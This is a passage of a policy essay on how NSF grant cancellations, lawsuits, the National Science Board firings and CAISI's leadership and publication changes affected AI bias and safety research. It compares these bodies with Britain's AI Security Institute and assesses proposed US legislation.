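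NSF began canceling grants the same day. It told researchers that the canceled awards included, but weren't limited to, those on DEI and misinformation. ThreatBeat's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* put the first cancellations at about 430 grants worth $328 million. It also reported that officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had arrived four days before the cancellations began.

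By late May 2025, NSF had reported more than 1,700 grant terminations, nearly 200 of them at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Later totals are lower because courts and the agency restored some grants. At the end of August, the volunteer database Grant Witness listed 1,552 canceled grants with about $860 million unspent, and another 417 that NSF had possibly reinstated, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. In June 2026, grants that were still canceled had $762 million unspent, and a new round of terminations was under way, according to Grant Witness' *NSF grant data update* (2026).

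Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the grants canceled by May 2025 were on Cruz's list. That overlap is large, since the list covered about one grant in ten and could not have included grants that began after April 2024. But most of the 3,483 grants on the list were not canceled.

Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs* cites an Urban Institute analysis which found that NSF had canceled 4% of its active projects by July 2025. Nearly 90% of the canceled grants used words such as "diverse" or "equitable", compared with about 50% of the rest. Out of every 1,000 grants, that means NSF canceled about 36 of the 516 that used such words (7%) and 4 of the 484 that didn't (less than 1%). Grants with the words were roughly eight times as likely to be canceled, but officials clearly did not cancel everything that a keyword search turned up.

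Nobody appears to have counted how many of the canceled grants were about AI bias. The computer science directorate accounts for 85 of the 1,043 terminations (8%) in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary*, and $44.6 million of the $616 million lost. Not all of those 85 grants concerned AI. Science education lost far more, with 417 grants and over half the money. Of the first 430 cancellations, nearly two dozen, or about one in 20, dealt with disinformation, election security or protecting computer systems.

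Research on AI bias and misinformation was probably a small part of the cancellations, but the field is also small. The last round of NSF's fairness program had only 13 projects, so losing even a dozen grants would matter a good deal to researchers in the field.

### One researcher's grant

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, had an NSF grant for work on AI literacy, meaning people's ability to understand and judge AI systems. NSF ended the grant in April 2025 without giving an official reason, as Zimmer and Miller (2025) reported in the New York Times. The project's abstract contained the word "misinformation".

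If that word was the reason, the grant was a poor target, because Republicans had objected to tools that help platforms remove posts, and teaching people how AI works doesn't do that. The administration also wanted more AI education, and on April 23 Trump signed an order to promote it in schools. Three days later, according to The Hechinger Report, NSF canceled a grant on the same subject held by Danaé Metaxa, a University of Pennsylvania computer scientist who was developing a curriculum on AI literacy.

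It is unclear whether Fiesler got her funding back. Grantees could appeal to NSF, but it had rejected at least one appeal by August 2025. Otherwise, their chances of recovering funding depended largely on who employed them.

### The lawsuits

Researchers at the University of California had the most success. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to two groups of them. According to Science (2025), one group studied what Lin called "blacklisted" DEI topics, and the other had received form letters with little explanation. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the agencies to reinstate about $324 million in grants, according to Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants* (2026). The court found that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by choosing which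 grants to cut based on the views they seemed to express.

The case covers only University of California researchers, so it does not help Fiesler in Colorado or Metaxa in Pennsylvania. A scientist at Berkeley could regain a grant to study discriminatory hiring software, but a scientist elsewhere who received an identical letter from NSF could not.

The Supreme Court had made other suits harder in August 2025. In a case about health research, it held that a district judge could rule on an agency's new grant policy but could not restore grants already canceled under it (The Washington Times, 2025). Claims for that money go to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. The legal recipient of an NSF grant is usually the university, so a researcher may have no way to bring such a claim if the university prefers not to sue.

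This division has hindered the broadest case against NSF. In June 2025 the American Association of Physics Teachers and other education and labor groups sued over about 1,600 canceled grants worth more than $1 billion. Judge Jia Cobb declined to restore the grants that September. She cited the Supreme Court's ruling and found that the groups hadn't shown NSF's new policies would cause them irreparable harm while the case went on, according to Higher Ed Dive. E&E News reported in *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants* that she also quoted a federal regulation that lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

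In March 2026 Cobb let part of the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026) reports that the surviving claims concern the 2025 change in priorities, which the groups say was unlawful. Both sides then asked her to decide the case without a trial. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* shows that the final papers were due on October 1, more than 15 months after the suit began. Even if the groups win completely, the ruling might come too late for a laboratory whose students have found other work.

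Humanities scholars won a similar case in May 2026. A federal judge called canceling grants over DEI "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. Future grantees may have weaker contract claims, because Trump's August 2025 order on grants also told agencies to write terms that let them end awards for their own convenience. The First Amendment would still apply, but researchers would have to show that officials discriminated against a viewpoint.

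### The National Science Board

Congress created the National Science Board as part of NSF in 1950 to set much of the agency's policy and to advise Congress and the president. The president appoints its 24 part-time expert members to six-year terms. Those terms are longer than a president's, so a new president normally inherits a board that earlier presidents appointed.

On April 24, 2026, Trump reportedly fired all of the board's members. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the news came from members who had received termination emails. The White House had not announced the firings, and the board's website still listed the fired members. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, suggested that Trump might replace them with loyalists.

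By then NSF had gone a year without a confirmed director and had lost about a third of its staff. A board with six-year terms is supposed to provide continuity at such a time. It is unclear how much difference the members would have made if they had stayed, since the same board was in place during the 2025 terminations and did not prevent them.

### CAISI under two presidents

CAISI first came under threat within weeks of Trump's inauguration. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of what was then the AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in early February 2025. According to reports later that month, the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The cuts would target employees on probation, usually in their first year, when federal workers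 are easiest to dismiss. The institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation, so the cuts threatened its existence whether or not the plan mentioned AI.

The institute kept operating under a new name, with narrower tasks. It continued to test for dangerous capabilities, and some of its staff stayed. Paul Christiano, whom the Biden administration had appointed over critics' objections, was still head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer, though CNN was calling him a former adviser by August. Up to early 2026, the part of the agenda that both administrations wanted had survived the change of president fairly well.

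#### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it decided to choose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

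Others describe a firing. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the White House removed him. The two versions differ on whether he was really in the job, but the reason could be the same in both, since "a different direction" could mean away from Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Someone could reasonably object to a recent Anthropic employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's products, but the department did not give that as its reason.

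Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. A Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office three weeks earlier, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

#### The halt to public reports

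On May 5, 2026, the center announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the center deleted the announcement. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had requested the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order it was preparing. Her sources said officials also told the center to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies.

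In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model tests while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

Senator Ted Budd noted in a June 26 letter to the White House that the order had given classified testing of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and had let the NSA's director decide when to share results with researchers. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

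Despite the halt, NIST published a preliminary assessment in July, done jointly with UK AISI, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But the center reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, even though Trump's own AI Action Plan called for it to study both and, where appropriate, publish the results.

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to explain by September 1 the changes of director, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. In his letter, released by Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), he also treated Fall's departure as another White House removal, which contradicts the Commerce Department's account. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied.

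The secrecy extended beyond CAISI. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

An agency can have reasonable grounds for withholding some results. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and the agency may need time to adjust to new rules. Neither reason justifies withholding data on how often a Chinese chatbot repeats Communist Party slogans.

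#### The reporting line

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. The account is consistent with the plan reported in October to move three senior officials from the center to the White House.

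Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. This is plausible. Transformer points out that UK AISI has influence partly because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. But UK AISI published its tests of Mythos within a week. If a center reports to the White House and publishes little, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered its findings.

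None of these events followed an election. CAISI had more trouble in its second year under Trump than in its first, when its work mattered less to the White House. After Mythos, several powerful offices wanted to control the testing of advanced models, and CAISI, with about 30 people, was poorly placed to compete with them.

### Why Britain's institute fared better

When Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, Starmer's government kept the institute, then eight months old, and a five-year award to RAi UK. Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute today, previously advised Sunak on AI. In the United States, someone apparently lost a similar job because of which AI company they had worked for.

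| | NSF's research grants | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NSF's duties are in statute, but a regulation lets it end individual grants | No statute of its own | No statute of its own |
| Budget | Set each year | Set each year, plus a one-time award | Planned to 2029/30 |
| Agreement between the main parties | Weak on discrimination and misinformation | Strong on security testing | Strong on security, weaker on bias |
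| Leadership | No confirmed director from April 2025 to at least April 2026 | Acting head since July 2026 | Director in post |
| Staff | Lost about a third from early 2025 to April 2026 | About 30 | At least three times CAISI's |

Legal status explains little of what happens to these bodies when the government changes. NSF has had its own statute for 76 years, yet it canceled the most research. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a statute.

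Agreement between the parties better explains which work survives. The main parties in each country wanted the government to test advanced models, and those tests continued. In the United States, research on discrimination and misinformation, which the parties disagree about, lost its funding. Labour also dropped bias from the institute's work within a year of taking office, so the institute continues but no longer studies everything its founder promised it would.

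Funding and staffing also affect how an institute fares when the government changes. A multi-year plan lets an institute hire people who would hesitate to join one that may run out of money in October. British civil servants normally stay when ministers leave, whereas each new American president replaces the senior officials in every department. An institute is especially vulnerable when it is young and many of its employees are on probation, and CAISI was about a year old when Trump took office.

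Britain's institute has not yet faced a hostile government, however. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all supported its main purpose. The next general election must take place by August 2029, and a new government could close the institute without passing a law.

### Putting CAISI into law

The House Science Committee's bill to write CAISI into law would make the center harder to abolish. Transformer argues that this would also help insulate the center from political influence and attract talented staff, who might otherwise worry about how long their jobs would last. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense departments, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with finding fault with American products.

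The bill probably would not have prevented much of what happened in 2026. The center's existence was never in question that year, and nothing in the published accounts of the bill would stop officials from replacing a director after four days or telling the center not to publish. A statute could make a formal transfer to the White House harder, but staff can report informally to anyone. NSF's experience also suggests caution, since Congress established both the agency and its board by law and neither had much protection in practice.

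A stronger bill would require the center to publish its findings, except material that it classifies or that would help an attacker, and would require the secretary to tell Congress why anything else was withheld. It could also set a fixed term for the director, but a fixed term offers little protection if the president can dismiss people at will, as the National Science Board's six-year terms illustrate. The duty to publish would probably be more effective, because lawmakers and journalists would notice if reports stopped.

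The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They put off deciding the amount of money and whether to keep a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Roll Call reports that Representative Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because he didn't yet know the right number.

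### Three proposals for a regulator

Members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would grant that blocking power but set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

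Any of these would back government testing with the legal power to block a dangerous model, which CAISI lacks. A regulator with that power would not depend on the companies' goodwill. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their mid-2026 models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have told the companies things they didn't publish.

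A regulator would also create its own supporters. Companies that have built their release schedules around its reviews may prefer a stable system to a new one every four years. But a president who wanted to weaken the regulator could appoint a permissive head, as presidents often do. All three proposals keep the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can fire at any time.

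Timing is another weakness, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in the summer of 2027, that would be around the end of 2028, just before the next president's inauguration in January 2029. The new administration would inherit an office with few staff and no track record, much as Trump inherited the AI Safety Institute.

Because these proposals concern advanced models, they would do little for research on discrimination. They would protect testing more than open-ended research of any kind, because a regulator needs an answer about the next model and can rarely wait five years for a better method.

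### Multi-year money and independent funders

Multi-year budgets would help with hiring and planning, but they don't prevent cancellation. Many of the grants that NSF ended in 2025 were multi-year awards, and the agency kept the unspent part. Britain's plan for UK AISI is only a guide, which ministers can change. Shorter grants are less exposed to a change of government, since a one-year AI Forge award will usually finish under the government that made it, but they are too short for long projects.

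An independent funder could offer more protection. Ministers can't choose individual projects for Britain's ARIA or its research councils. This independence rests partly on political culture, because ministers who interfered would face complaints from both parties. But Kyle's 2025 letter to the Alan Turing Institute shows that ministers can still apply pressure. The nearest equivalent in the United States was the National Science Board, and Trump reportedly dismissed all its members by email.

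Spreading the money across countries may be safer. The Alignment Project has funders in three governments as well as companies and charities, so losing any one of them would shrink the program but not necessarily end it. Discrimination research has no comparable fund, though the European Union's research program supports some of it. An international fund can't replace a body such as NSF, but it could sustain a small field while one government is hostile to it.

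### What an elected government may change

There is a serious democratic objection to treating political change as a danger to research, as much of this discussion does. Public research money belongs to voters. Biden's White House told science agencies to consider diversity in all their planning, and nobody elected the review panels that carried out the policy. Trump campaigned against DEI and won. If one president may steer research toward a subject, the next may steer it away. If no election could change a research agenda, the public would have no control over the priorities of whoever wrote it. People who now want to protect research on AI bias might not want the same protection for a program they disliked.

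This is a good argument for letting governments write new calls for proposals, close programs and choose the heads of agencies. It is a much weaker argument for canceling grants that scientists have already won. Those scientists met the published criteria, including criteria that Congress required, and then hired staff and admitted students because they had the award. Cancellation also wastes money. If NSF ends a three-year, $600,000 project after two years, it saves $200,000 and may get nothing usable for the $400,000 it has spent.

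Defenders of the cancellations can reply that a departing government could limit its successor's spending choices by making many five-year awards in its last months. That is a fair worry, but agencies could address it without cancelling grants by form letter. They could let each project run to the end of its current funded year, give a specific reason for ending it, and pay for students to finish. A new government would then wait up to a year to redirect the money.

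The distinction between future calls and existing awards also matters legally. The Ninth Circuit objected that officials had ignored the grant programs' purposes and singled out grants for their apparent views. A government that openly closes a program for everyone has a stronger legal position.

But this distinction protects researchers better than it protects a research agenda. NSF ended its fairness program by no longer inviting applications, without canceling any awards or being sued. A court can order NSF to finish paying for an existing study of biased hiring software, but it is very unlikely to order the agency to fund a new one.
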